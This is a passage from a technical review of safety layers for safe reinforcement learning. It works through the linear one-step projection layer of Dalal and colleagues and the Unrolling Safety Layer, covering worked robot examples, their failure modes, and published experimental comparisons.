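| CarButton2 (5.0) | 4.04 ± 4.46 | 6.49 ± 3.19 | 6.32 ± 2.23 | 2.48 ± 3.32 | 6.45 ± 2.44 | 7.69 ± 0.62 |
| FetchReach (5.0) | 3.18 ± 1.05 | 3.91 ± 3.07 | 3.20 ± 1.11 | 1.98 ± 4.65 | −1.53 ± 6.51 | 3.92 ± 2.51 |
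| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 0.32 ± 0.63 | 2.71 ± 5.70 | 0.20 ± 0.40 | 3.19 ± 3.43 | 4.13 ± 1.29 | 3.76 ± 2.70 |

Bethell and colleagues report that USC reduces violations by about 40%. On the two button tasks, that is roughly the difference between USC and an agent with no safety critic, whose average costs were 9.50 and 10.30. USC has little or no cost advantage over the other critics. The ordinary critic had a lower average cost than USC on CarButton1, CarButton2 and FetchReach, and the conservative critic had a lower one on CarButton1. USC's average cost was above the limit on four of the six tasks.

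Every difference in cost between USC and the other two critics also lies within the reported spread. On CarGoal2, for example, USC's average cost is 0.60 below the ordinary critic's, with spreads of 1.27 and 2.00. In their three-page paper, Bethell and colleagues don't say how many runs they used or what the ± figures mean. If these are standard deviations over many runs, some of the differences could still be real. USC's clearest gain is in reward on CarButton2, where it earned 7.69 and the ordinary critic 2.48, but its average cost there was also higher, at 6.32 against 4.04.

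The evidence on slopes is stronger. For CarGoal2, Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's map of costs with the true one. The mean squared error of the gradient was 0.10 ± 0.06 for USC, 0.58 ± 0.29 for the ordinary critic and 1.95 ± 1.37 for the conservative one, and USC's range overlaps neither of the others. These results support the claim that a conservative critic distorts the slope, at least on that task. Yet although USC's gradient error was nearly twenty times smaller than the conservative critic's, its agent was only slightly better, with reward higher by 0.19 and cost lower by 0.23.

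The conservative critic had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe regions, at 0.04 ± 0.03, compared with 0.08 ± 0.05 for USC and 0.09 ± 0.09 for the ordinary critic, although these ranges overlap. This contrast matters more for a layer that only accepts or rejects actions, which can work with a distorted gradient as long as safe and unsafe actions fall on the correct sides of a threshold. A layer that alters actions by following the gradient needs it to be accurate, because a wrong gradient may steer the robot towards the wall.

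## Projecting an action onto a safe set with a one-step linear model

A cost critic predicts harm many steps ahead, and it learns from targets that contain its own errors. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) predicted a physical measurement one step ahead, which is much easier. It could be the temperature in a data centre, the angle of a robot's joint or a car's distance from an obstacle. Such a signal changes smoothly and sensors measure it at every step, so a model can learn from ordinary steps as well as from accidents. Their safety layer then computes the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the predicted signal within its limit.

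### How actions move a safety signal

Let $\bar c(s)$ be the value of the signal in state $s$ and $C$ its upper limit. (For a quantity that must stay high, such as distance to a wall, the signal is its negative.) Dalal and colleagues model the next value as

$$\bar c(s')\approx \bar c(s)+g(s;w)^\top a.$$

$g$ is a neural network with weights $w$. It takes the state as input and outputs one coefficient for each component of the action, estimating how much the signal rises per unit of that component. The prediction is linear in the action within each state, but the coefficients can differ between states. For example, the coefficient for forward motion should be large when a robot faces a wall and near zero when it drives parallel to the wall. If there are several signals, each has its own network.

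Training is ordinary regression on a set $D$ of recorded steps:

$$\min_w \sum_{(s,a,s')\in D}\Big(\bar c(s')-\big(\bar c(s)+g(s;w)^\top a\big)\Big)^2.$$

The target $\bar c(s')$ is measured, so errors in one state's estimate do not spread to another's, whereas in temporal-difference learning they do. The recorded actions can also come from any source. Dalal and colleagues were thinking of logs from industrial systems run by people or by software too complicated to describe as a policy. In their experiments, they generated the data with 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, trained $g$ once and froze it. Ten hidden neurons were enough, and training $g$ further during reinforcement learning brought no benefit.

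### The smallest correction

Write $\mu$ for the proposed action. The layer solves a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints:

$$\min_a\;\tfrac12\|a-\mu\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c_i(s)+g_i(s)^\top a\le C_i\ \text{ for every signal } i.$$

A general solver can compute this projection iteratively, which is how *OptLayer* (2017) enforces designer-written constraints. Dalal and colleagues instead derived a formula by assuming that at most one constraint is active, meaning that it restricts the best action.

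The derivation takes a few lines. For a single constraint with multiplier $\lambda\ge0$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(a,\lambda)=\tfrac12\|a-\mu\|^2+\lambda\big(\bar c+g^\top a-C\big).$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $a^*=\mu-\lambda g$. The optimality conditions also require $\lambda$ to be zero unless the signal lands exactly on its limit. So if the proposed action already meets the limit, $\lambda=0$ and the action passes unchanged. Otherwise $\bar c+g^\top a^*=C$, and substituting $a^*$ into this equation gives

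$$\lambda=\left[\frac{g^\top\mu+\bar c-C}{g^\top g}\right]^+,\qquad a^*=\mu-\lambda g,$$

where $[x]^+$ is the larger of $x$ and 0. The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit according to the model. Geometrically, a flat boundary separates permitted actions from forbidden ones, and the layer moves a forbidden action to the boundary by the shortest route.

The formula needs only a few multiplications, and a training algorithm can pass gradients through it. Dalal and colleagues had first tried a network that took the state and action as inputs, and they corrected actions by gradient descent on its output. This method also produced safe actions, but it needed many computation steps per action and careful tuning, and it could get stuck in a local minimum.

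Consider a robot in a room one unit wide, with the signal measuring its position, the wall at 1 and the limit at 0.8. The action consists of a forward and a sideways velocity, each between −1 and 1. The robot is at 0.6, the actor proposes $(0.8,\,0)$ and the network outputs $g=(0.5,\,0.1)$. The predicted position is $0.6+0.4=1.0$, which is 0.2 over the limit, so

$$\lambda=\frac{0.2}{0.5^2+0.1^2}=\frac{0.2}{0.26}\approx0.77,\qquad a^*\approx(0.8,0)-0.77\,(0.5,0.1)\approx(0.42,\,-0.08).$$

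The robot drives forward at about half the proposed speed and drifts slightly sideways, since sideways motion also has a small effect on the signal. The model predicts a position of exactly 0.8. A smallest-change correction always puts the predicted value on the limit, so the only way to leave room for error is to set $C$ short of the real danger.

### Errors in the coefficients

If the true first coefficient is 1.0 instead of 0.5, the corrected action takes the robot to $0.6+0.42-0.01\approx1.01$, and it hits the wall. With the correct coefficients, the safety layer would have reduced the robot's forward velocity to 0.21.

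An untrained network causes worse trouble. Suppose it outputs $g=(0.01,\,0)$. With the robot at 0.6, the predicted next position is 0.608, and the layer approves the proposal of 0.8 without change. It goes on approving such proposals until the robot is practically at the limit. Once the robot has reached 0.85, the predicted excess is 0.058, and

$$\lambda=\frac{0.058}{0.01^2}=580,\qquad a^*=(0.8-5.8,\;0)=(-5.0,\;0).$$

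The formula gives a change of 5.8, but velocities can range only from −1 to 1. Clipping the result to −1 gives full reverse, which is correct only because the untrained output happened to have the right sign. With $g=(-0.01,\,0)$, the same calculation gives $+5.0$, and the robot drives toward the wall at full speed. Without pretraining, the layer does nothing at a safe distance and overcorrects near the wall, possibly in the wrong direction.

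A small term added to the denominator prevents the extreme values. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* applies a similar formula to an ensemble of critics and divides by $\|g\|^2+\sigma^2/\lambda_s$, where $\sigma$ measures disagreement within the ensemble and $\lambda_s$ is a penalty on exceeding the limit. If the added term is 0.01, the change of 5.8 shrinks to 0.057. The drawback is that the layer corrects less when the critics disagree more.

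### The four simulated tasks

Dalal and colleagues tested their layer on four tasks in a physics simulator. In the two Ball tasks, one on a line and one in a cube, the agent sets a ball's velocity to keep it near a target that jumps to a new random position every 2 seconds. In the two Spaceship tasks, one in a corridor and one in a diamond-shaped arena, the agent fires thrusters to reach a fixed target, and its only reward is 1,000 points for getting there. An episode ends as soon as the ball leaves its box or the ship's bow touches a wall. The agent learned with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an off-policy actor-critic method whose actor outputs a single action instead of probabilities.

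Dalal and colleagues compared DDPG with the safety layer, plain DDPG, and DDPG with a shaped reward. The shaped reward penalised the agent for coming near a boundary, by 1 point in the Ball tasks and 1,000 in the Spaceship tasks. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, from 0.08 to 0.23, and used the best one for each task. They ran 10 random seeds.

With the safety layer, no evaluation episode ended in a violation on any task or seed. When the reward was shaped instead, a significant share of episodes ended at a boundary at every zone width, and the best width varied by task with no visible pattern.

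The layer also made learning faster. It gave the highest reward on both Ball tasks, and on the Spaceship tasks it was the only method that learned a reasonable policy. Dalal and colleagues attribute this to episodes ending early when the agent hits a wall. An agent that keeps hitting walls rarely reaches the target, so it rarely receives the reward it needs to learn from. Part of the gain therefore depends on the rule that contact ends the episode. Without that rule, plain DDPG would have more chances to find the target.

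### Conditions behind the zero-violation result

The count of zero excludes the pretraining. Each of the 1,000 random-action episodes ran until it reached a time limit or the agent violated a constraint, and Dalal and colleagues do not report how many ended in a violation. A robot learning in a real room would have these collisions before the count began. The other two arms had no pretraining, so all their early violations could be counted.

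Dalal and colleagues answer that real installations often already have logs, along with a conservative backup controller that takes over when a measurement reaches its limit. That is a fair description of a data centre, but it is less clear whether the logs would be good enough. When the researchers generated their own data by drawing one random action per episode and holding it fixed, $g$ predicted the signal more accurately than when they drew a new action at every step, but the resulting safety layer was worse. They conclude that the variety of the data matters more than the prediction error.

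The robot example suggests why. Suppose that in a certain state the data contain only the action $(0.8,\,0)$, which raised the signal by 0.4. The coefficients $(0.5,\,0.1)$ and $(0.5,\,0.9)$ both fit this perfectly, because the second component was always zero. With $(0.5,\,0.9)$ the layer corrects the proposal to about $(0.71,\,-0.17)$, relying mostly on a sideways movement that actually has little effect. The robot ends up at 0.94 instead of 0.8. Low error on recorded actions is weak evidence that the model can predict the effects of actions nobody took, which the layer needs to know. Logs from careful operators, who respond to similar situations in similar ways, may well have this weakness.

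Dalal and colleagues ran one evaluation episode after each training episode and plotted the violations in the evaluation episodes. They state that the agent never violated its constraints during training, but the plots exclude the training episodes, in which DDPG normally adds random noise to the agent's actions. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) extends the layer to several agents and adds the noise after the correction. Since a corrected action is exactly on the limit, symmetric noise then pushes it over about half the time, and only the gap between the limit and the real danger protects the agent.

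In the Ball tasks, the layer's limits lay 0.1 inside the walls of a box one unit wide, and in the Spaceship tasks they lay 0.05 inside the walls. The ball's targets also never appeared within 0.2 of a wall, so the agent lost little by keeping away from the boundary. The experiments therefore don't show how the layer performs when the best policy runs close to a limit, as it does for a car that has to pass through a narrow gap.

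Finally, all the signals were smooth. With a cost of either 0 or 1, a model that adds a small correction to the current value has little to learn from until contact occurs. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) uses the same closed form, with the previous step's cost in place of $\bar c(s)$ and a limit of 0.02, and trains $g$ alongside the policy. If the previous step had a cost of 1 and $g$ has length 0.1, the formula changes the action by roughly 10. In their later six-task comparison, which used a binary cost, Zhang and colleagues found this type of layer comparatively ineffective and attributed much of this to errors in the linear approximation. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) raises a similar concern about electricity networks, whose behaviour can be highly non-linear.

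An independent test gave mixed results even with continuous constraints. In *safe-control-gym*, Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) added a pretrained safety layer to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm. When balancing a pole on a cart, the agent eventually spent about as little time violating constraints as two controllers that started from a physical model, but those controllers needed far less data, even though their starting model was badly wrong. The researchers also gave a simulated drone a path that lay partly outside its permitted region. A model-based controller found a compromise that respected the limits, while PPO with the layer struggled to both follow the path and stay inside the region.

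### Several limits at once

Suppose a robot driving into a corner is at 0.6 in both directions, with a limit of 0.8 and a wall at 1 in each. The coefficients are $(0.5,\,0)$ for one wall and $(0,\,0.5)$ for the other. The actor proposes $(0.9,\,0.8)$, so the multipliers are 1.0 and 0.8. The closed form of Dalal and colleagues applies only the correction with the largest multiplier, giving $(0.4,\,0.8)$, and the robot reaches the second wall. The full quadratic program corrects for both walls and gives $(0.4,\,0.4)$. Dalal and colleagues report that corners caused no problems in their tasks, where the layer could correct for the remaining wall on the next step.

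Choosing the constraint with the largest multiplier can also fail when only one constraint is active. Suppose one signal has coefficients $(1,\,0)$ and can rise by 0.2 before reaching its limit, and another has coefficients $(0.1,\,0)$ and can rise by 0.05. For a proposed action of $(1,\,0)$, the multipliers are 0.8 and 5. The formula uses the second signal and reduces the action to $(0.5,\,0)$, which raises the first signal by 0.5, more than the 0.2 allowed. The correct action is $(0.2,\,0)$. The published proof fails because it shows that the inactive constraints are satisfied at the corrected action, but the formula computes their multipliers at the proposed action.

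A simple fix is to choose the constraint that needs the longest correction, $\lambda\|g\|$, which is 0.8 versus 0.5 here. If only one constraint is active at the optimum, this rule always finds it, because meeting all the limits takes at least as long a move as meeting any one of them. The error hardly matters when all the signals are distances in the same units, as in the four tasks, but it could matter a great deal in a layer that monitors both a temperature and a pressure.

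Dalal and colleagues suggest merging constraints, for instance by treating the distance to the nearest of two walls as a single signal. They got similar results when they tried this on the simplest task. But the nearest distance has a kink wherever two walls are equally near. In the middle of a corridor, the coefficient for sideways motion switches sign as the nearest wall changes from left to right. *Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026), a method for planning with safety constraints, notes that enforcing one active constraint doesn't in general satisfy the others. It enforces every constraint whose value is within a small tolerance of the tightest.

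*Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (2025) replaces the largest constraint violation with a smooth approximation, which keeps the correction in closed form when there are many constraints. If $x_i$ is the amount by which signal $i$ exceeds its limit, the usual smooth approximation to the largest $x_i$ is $\frac1\kappa\log\sum_i e^{\kappa x_i}$. With $K$ constraints, this is higher than the true maximum by at most $(\log K)/\kappa$. For ten constraints and $\kappa=50$, that is 0.046, so the layer may start correcting while every signal is still up to 0.046 below its limit. A larger $\kappa$ reduces this margin but brings back the sharp bend of the true maximum.

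An exact solution is practical when the action has few components. *CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) corrects the three torques that turn a simulated drone. It imposes four limits on the drone's tilt and a fifth condition that makes the drone settle after a disturbance. In three dimensions, at most three independent constraints can be active together, so there are $1+5+10+10=26$ possible sets of active constraints. The layer solves the equations for each set, discards solutions that break any constraint, and keeps the one closest to the proposed torque. It can check the sets in parallel, so it is fast enough for thousands of simultaneous simulations.

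Cesareo and colleagues trained the drone with PPO and measured how far it strayed from its path. On the training path, the average error fell from 0.157 metres without a layer to 0.069 with the exact layer, and the drone had no roll violations when it started on the path. They also tried applying the tilt and settling rules one after another instead of solving for them together. This raised the error on two unfamiliar paths, from 0.11 to 0.24 metres on one and from 0.04 to 0.35 on the other, because the settling rule could shrink the torque to almost nothing when the drone most needed it.

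### When no available action meets the limit

Quadratic programs can also have no solution. Suppose the robot is at 0.85 with a limit of 0.8 and a true coefficient of 0.02. Full reverse takes it only to 0.83, so no velocity between −1 and 1 meets the limit. The closed form still returns a number, and clipping it to −1 gives the best action available. A general solver reports failure instead, so the designer has to decide which action the robot takes. Cesareo and colleagues use the uncorrected action, which for this robot could mean driving on towards the wall.

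The solver never failed in any test, but the drone exceeded its tilt limits when it started far from its path. The optimization problem doesn't limit torque, so some of its solutions may have required more torque than the motors could deliver.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues measured how often failure occurs and what it costs. They trained three simulated agents to reach separate targets without colliding. Each agent's action is an acceleration, and the layer handles six collision constraints together. One version enforces them strictly. The other lets signal $i$ exceed its limit by an amount $\epsilon_i\ge0$ at a price $\rho$:

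$$\min_{a,\epsilon}\;\|a-\mu\|^2+\rho\sum_i\epsilon_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c_i(s)+g_i(s)^\top a\le C_i+\epsilon_i .$$

If $\rho$ is larger than every multiplier in the strict program, this version gives the same action whenever the strict program has a solution. When the strict program has no solution, the layer still returns an action that keeps the total excess small. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues set $\rho$ to 1,000. The multiplier in the robot example is around 1, so this value would leave the action unchanged.

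Under normal conditions, neither version had any violations in training or testing. The two differed when the agents could start in unsafe positions, or when random disturbances moved them after each step. The table gives the average number of collisions over 8,000 training episodes, from ten runs.

| Condition | No layer | Strict limits | Limits with a price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe starting positions | 174,267 | 27,210 | 3,977 |
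| Random disturbances | 194,844 | 112,190 | 3,899 |

The optimization program had no solution at some point in 20.9% of episodes with unsafe starts and 56.7% of those with disturbances. In those cases the strict layer could not correct the action, and under disturbances it prevented less than half of the collisions. The version with a penalty prevented about 98% in both conditions. With unsafe starts it earned noticeably less reward than the strict version (−136 against −84), but under disturbances it earned about the same. The strict layer had no violations under normal conditions but more than 100,000 collisions once disturbances moved the agents. These simulated worlds are small, but the result is a reason for caution about the original record of zero violations.

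### Momentum and delayed harm

A one-step check, like a per-step cost limit, can come too late to stop a fast-moving robot. Even over one step, the model of Dalal and colleagues omits motion that continues by itself, so it predicts no change in the signal when the action is zero. That prediction is roughly right for the ball, whose velocity the agent sets directly, but not for a ship, which keeps moving when its thrusters are off.

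Suppose a ship is heading for a wall at 0.5 units per second, each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and full thrust accelerates it at 1 unit per second squared. In one step the ship coasts 0.05 units, while full thrust shifts its position by only $\tfrac12\times1\times0.1^2=0.005$. Training on random actions doesn't help. Thrusts in opposite directions are equally common, so the regression recovers the coefficient of 0.005 and leaves the coasting as noise.

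With such a small coefficient, the formula works almost like a switch. A predicted excess of 0.01 produces a change of $0.01/0.005=2$, the whole range from full thrust forward to full reverse. The layer therefore brakes hard at the limit, and it prevents a collision only if the gap between the limit and the wall is longer than the stopping distance. This ship needs $v^2/2$ units to stop from speed $v$. It stops within 0.045 units from a speed of 0.3 units per second, just inside the gap of 0.05 that Dalal and colleagues used. At 0.5 units per second it needs 0.125 units and hits the wall. Because the stopping distance grows with the square of speed, an agent that learns to fly twice as fast needs four times the gap.

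Dalal and colleagues limit their claim to physical systems in which an adjustment over one or a few steps can restore safety, and they say that inertia requires reasonable slack in the limits. But the slack has to be large enough for the agent's fastest approach to a limit, and nobody knows that speed before training. Slack that large also keeps a slow agent out of much of the room.

The linear model works better when it includes the motion that would happen without any action. Cesareo and colleagues include the rotation that would happen with no torque, which they calculate from the drone's known physics. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first cancels the drift towards a constraint and then chooses the rest of the action. For many practical systems, its method requires at least as many independent action components as active constraints.

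Neither change is enough when the harm takes longer to appear. Turning off a cooling pump may leave the temperature at a distant sensor unchanged for several minutes. A model fitted to one-step data then has a coefficient near zero for the pump, so the layer lets the action through no matter how accurate the regression is. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the layer's poor results in their comparison to its looking only one step ahead.

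Without a physical model, a safety layer that looks further ahead has to learn about later consequences from experience. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a quadratic program but uses reinforcement learning to set its parameters, so that the check covers future steps as well as the next one. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) makes a smaller change to the layer of Dalal and colleagues, replacing $g$ in their derivation with the slope of a long-run cost estimate. The correction can then account for a collision many steps away, but it again depends on how accurate a cost critic is early in training.

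## Correcting actions with an estimate of long-run cost

The ship that flies towards a wall at 0.5 units per second needs 0.125 units to stop. If the wall is 0.13 units away, the ship has to start braking now. After one step, full thrust forward and full reverse lead to positions only 0.01 units apart, so a one-step model barely distinguishes the available actions. Their long-run costs are very different. If the ship brakes now and keeps braking, it stops short of the wall and its future cost is 0. If it thrusts forward for one step, it can no longer avoid a collision two steps later, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the future cost is about 0.98.

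A layer with an accurate cost critic can therefore brake in time without a physical model. With a bound of 0.1 on $Q_C(s,a)$, it rejects any action that makes a collision certain within the next 229 steps, since $0.99^{229}$ is about 0.1.

An estimate of long-run cost is harder to learn than a one-step prediction, because the critic's targets contain its own errors. Long-run cost is also usually nonlinear in the action, so the layer can no longer use a simple formula to find the nearest action with $Q_C(s,a)\le\delta$ and has to search for one. The search follows the slope of the critic's output, so both the slope and the value at the proposed action have to be accurate.

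One compromise is to project each action onto a linear approximation of the constraint on long-run cost. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a 2019 method that does this with a constraint derived from a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that bounds future cost. The approximate constraint has a straight boundary, as in the one-step layer, but it is accurate only near the action at which the method computes it.

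### The Unrolling Safety Layer

Zhang and colleagues chose to search in small steps. Their Unrolling Safety Layer takes its name from the practice of writing out a fixed number of optimisation steps one after another, like the layers of a network. It works best when the proposed action is already nearly safe, so they also train the actor to respect the cost bound. The actor $\pi$, which outputs a single action in each state, minimises

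$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s))+\kappa\,\max\big\{0,\;Q_C(s,\pi(s))-\delta\big\}\Big],$$

where $D$ is the replay buffer, $\delta=0.1$ and $\kappa=5$. The actor pays nothing while its estimated cost is within the bound and $\kappa$ per unit of excess.

A penalty of this shape is called exact because a finite $\kappa$ can give the same solution as the constraint. Suppose that in some state the action is a forward speed $a$ between −1 and 1, the reward critic gives $Q=a$, and the cost critic gives $Q_C=0.5a^2$ for forward motion. The fastest speed that keeps the cost within a bound of 0.1 is $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.447$. With $\kappa=5$, going slightly faster adds 1 unit of reward per unit of speed but about $5\times0.447\approx2.2$ units of penalty, so the actor's best choice is to stay at $\sqrt{0.2}$. With $\kappa=2$, the penalty is too weak, and the actor's best choice is 0.5, where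 the cost is 0.125 and exceeds the bound.

$\kappa$ has to be at least as large as the highest Lagrange multiplier required in any state, which is 2.24 in this example. If the reward were ten times larger, the multiplier would be 22.4, and with $\kappa=5$ the actor would choose full speed. Nobody knows the required value in advance. Zhang and colleagues used 5 on every task, and when they varied $\kappa$ on one task, the learning curves were almost identical once $\kappa$ was large enough. A fixed penalty also avoids the delay of a Lagrangian method, whose multiplier takes time to rise.

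When the agent acts, the layer starts from the proposed action $a^0$ and applies

$$a^{k+1}=a^k-\frac{\eta}{Z_k}\,\nabla_a\big[Q_C(s,a^k)-\delta\big]^+,$$

where $[x]^+$ is the larger of $x$ and 0. $Z_k$ is the size of the largest component of the gradient. Dividing by it means that the component with the steepest slope always moves by exactly $\eta=0.05$, and the others move in proportion. As soon as the estimated cost is at or below $\delta$, the bracket is zero and the action stops changing. The layer also stops after 20 steps, whether or not it has met the bound.

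Zhang and colleagues chose twenty steps of 0.05, which add up to 1, so that the layer could take an action from 1 down to 0. The layer can therefore change full speed forward to a stop, but not to full reverse.

In the example, suppose the actor proposes a speed of 0.6. The estimated cost is 0.18, which exceeds the bound of 0.1. The slope is positive, so the layer reduces the speed to 0.55, where the cost is 0.151. It continues through 0.50 (cost 0.125) and 0.45 (0.101) and stops at 0.40 (0.080). The final speed is slightly lower than necessary, because 0.447 would have met the bound. A single linear correction would have left the speed too high. At 0.6 the slope is 0.6 and the excess cost is 0.08, so the formula reduces the speed by 0.133 to 0.467, where the true cost is still 0.109.

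The published algorithm computes the critic's target using the actor's uncorrected action at the next step. So $Q_C$ estimates the long-run cost if the layer corrects the current action and never intervenes again. Where later corrections would reduce that cost, the estimate is somewhat too high, which makes the layer slightly more cautious.

### When the slope has the wrong sign

Now suppose the critic outputs $0.33-0.25a$ in the same state, while the true cost is still $0.5a^2$. At the proposed speed of 0.6, the estimate equals the true cost of 0.18. But the estimate's slope is negative, so the layer speeds the robot up.

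| Corrections made | Speed | Estimated cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.168 | 0.211 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.155 | 0.245 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.143 | 0.281 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.130 | 0.320 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.118 | 0.361 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.405 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.093 | 0.451 |

After seven corrections, the estimate meets the bound and the layer stops. The estimated cost has halved, but the true cost is two and a half times what it was, so the robot would have been safer without the layer. Comparing estimated with measured costs for the proposed actions would not have revealed the problem, because the critic's estimate was accurate for the only action the actor proposed.

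A critic could learn from reasonable data to estimate a lower cost for higher speeds. If the robot usually slows down near walls, slow driving and contact occur together in the replay buffer. The network may then attribute the cost of contact to low speed until it learns to separate the effects of speed and position.

The normalisation makes small errors in the slope matter more. With a single action component, dividing by $Z_k$ leaves only the sign of the slope, so a slope of −0.001 moves the action as far as a slope of −10. At the very start of training, the cost estimates are near zero and the layer does nothing. Slightly later, the critic may have learned that a region is dangerous without learning which actions make it so. Its estimates there are above 0.1 but barely vary with the action, so the layer takes all twenty steps in a nearly arbitrary direction. The linear layer has a different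 problem, since a tiny slope makes its correction enormous.

Penalising the actor doesn't protect against a wrong slope in the cost estimate, because the actor learns from the same critic. In the example, the reward and the mistaken cost estimate both push the actor towards higher speed.

### Six tasks, during training and afterwards

Zhang and colleagues compared six agents on six simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. In SpeedLimit, a four-legged robot runs under a speed limit. Stabilization is the pole-balancing task, and in PathTracking a drone must follow a circle without leaving a permitted area. In PandaPush, a robot arm pushes one cube past another, and in SafeDriving a car drives in traffic. The sixth is a navigation task from Safety Gym. All the agents used TD3 as their underlying algorithm, and the cost was always 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise.

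The table shows the percentage of steps with a cost on five of the tasks. Recovery RL is the method that hands control to a backup policy.

| Task | Period | No protection | Linear layer | Recovery RL | Unrolling layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | All of training | 62.56 | 8.00 | 8.25 | 0.63 |
| | At the end | 95.34 | 12.73 | 15.10 | 0.63 |
| Stabilization | All of training | 20.01 | 18.27 | 16.63 | 1.77 |
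| | At the end | 12.89 | 6.98 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| PathTracking | All of training | 42.22 | 39.44 | 25.08 | 5.36 |
| | At the end | 48.40 | 18.79 | 6.22 | 0.17 |
| PandaPush | All of training | 12.35 | 12.89 | 6.17 | 1.56 |
| | At the end | 12.56 | 6.28 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| SafeDriving | All of training | 6.22 | 3.96 | 5.42 | 1.30 |
| | At the end | 3.81 | 2.59 | 2.83 | 0.85 |

The unrolling layer had the lowest rate in every row. On SpeedLimit, its final rate was 0.63% ± 0.55 (95% confidence interval), compared with 12.73% ± 2.71 for the linear layer, a gap far larger than the uncertainty. On the Safety Gym task, the linear layer's final policy was hardly safer than the unprotected one, at 5.17% against 5.41%.

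The unrolling layer's advantage over the best method without a safety layer is smaller. Feasible Actor-Critic, a Lagrangian method that learns a separate multiplier for each state, finished at 1.07% on SpeedLimit and earned slightly more reward than the unrolling layer. On SafeDriving it finished at 0.66%, below the unrolling layer's 0.85%, and both had a rate of 1.30% during training. The unrolling layer was much better on PathTracking, where Feasible Actor-Critic had rates of 11.92% during training and 6.33% at the end.

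SpeedLimit gives the most striking result but little evidence about dangerous early exploration. The unprotected robot broke the limit on 62.56% of steps over all of training but on 95.34% at the end, so it was safer earlier, presumably because it had not yet learned to run fast.

Stabilization and PathTracking are better tests of early training. On Stabilization, the agent with the unrolling layer had no violations once trained, but its violation rate over the whole of training was 1.77%. If those violations all came in the first tenth of training, the rate in that period was about 18%, close to the unprotected agent's average of 20%. The same assumption gives roughly 52% for PathTracking. The violations may have been more spread out, but these averages are compatible with a very unsafe start. Zhang and colleagues say they aimed for a safe finished policy and did not try to prevent every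 violation during training.

### The penalty and the correction separately

Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with only one of the two components. These are the percentages of costly steps.

| Version | SpeedLimit, training | SpeedLimit, end | PathTracking, training | PathTracking, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and correction | 0.63 | 0.63 | 5.35 | 0.09 |
| Penalty only | 2.53 | 5.05 | 8.74 | 0.49 |
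| Correction only | 13.25 | 38.87 | 18.24 | 0.62 |
| Neither | 62.56 | 95.34 | 42.22 | 24.20 |

(The final PathTracking rates for the full method and the unprotected agent are half those in the main comparison. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, so only comparisons within this table are safe.)

With correction alone, the robot on SpeedLimit still broke the limit on 38.87% of steps. Its actor had learned to run as fast as possible, so the actions it proposed were far from any safe action, and the search often failed to reach one. On PathTracking, where the unprotected policy was less extreme, correction alone reduced the final violation rate to 0.62%. However, it earned a reward of only about 212, compared with 245 for the unprotected agent and 242 for the full method.

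The penalty accounts for most of the improvement on both tasks. On SpeedLimit, it cut the final violation rate from 95.34% to 5.05%, and adding the correction lowered it to 0.63%. The layer therefore mainly removes the violations that remain once the actor has learned to avoid most of them, which it has not yet done at the start of training.

The search makes the unrolling layer slower than the alternatives. On a desktop computer, it took 2.5 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.8 for the linear layer, 0.6 for Recovery RL and 0.5 for the policy alone. Zhang and colleagues found that five corrections were enough in most steps on SpeedLimit, so a lower cap on corrections could save some time.

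### Why the linear layer lost its clean record

The linear layer of Dalal and colleagues had no violations in evaluation, but its model was trained before reinforcement learning began. In *SafeRL-Kit*, the software used for the six-task comparison, the model isn't trained beforehand. The training rates also include the first fifth of training, a warm-up period when the linear layer doesn't correct any actions.

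The binary cost probably matters more. With the previous cost in place of a measured signal, the model has to fit

$$c_t-c_{t-1}\approx g(s_t)^\top a_t.$$

Suppose the four-legged robot stays above the speed limit for 100 consecutive steps. The cost rises from 0 to 1 on the first step and then stays at 1, so the change in cost, which is the training target, is zero for the other 99. The regression learns that the actions that keep the robot speeding have no effect on the cost. When the previous cost is 1 and the limit is 0.1, the layer needs an action with a predicted drop of 0.9, but the learned coefficients are close to zero. Using speed itself as the cost would have given the model a useful training target at every step.

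The comparison shows that the linear layer is a poor choice when the only safety signal is a cost of 0 or 1. It does not contradict the original result, which used smooth, measured signals.

Binary costs may not be the whole explanation. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both layers on a simulated car at junctions without traffic lights. Their cost rose gradually as the car approached another vehicle or the edge of the road, with an extra penalty for a collision. With the linear layer, 22.5% of episodes ended in a collision or other violation, compared with 21.1% for SAC without protection. That difference is small relative to the standard deviations of 14.5 and 10.7 points, but there is no sign that the layer helped. The rate was 11.5% with the unrolling layer and 15.0% with Recovery RL, although the Recovery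 RL car also got stuck in 42% of episodes.

In denser traffic, the unrolling layer's rate rose to 16.5% and the linear layer's to 36.1%. Li and colleagues' method did better than either, at 4.5% in normal traffic, but it corrected actions with a known model of how cars move, which the two learned layers lacked.

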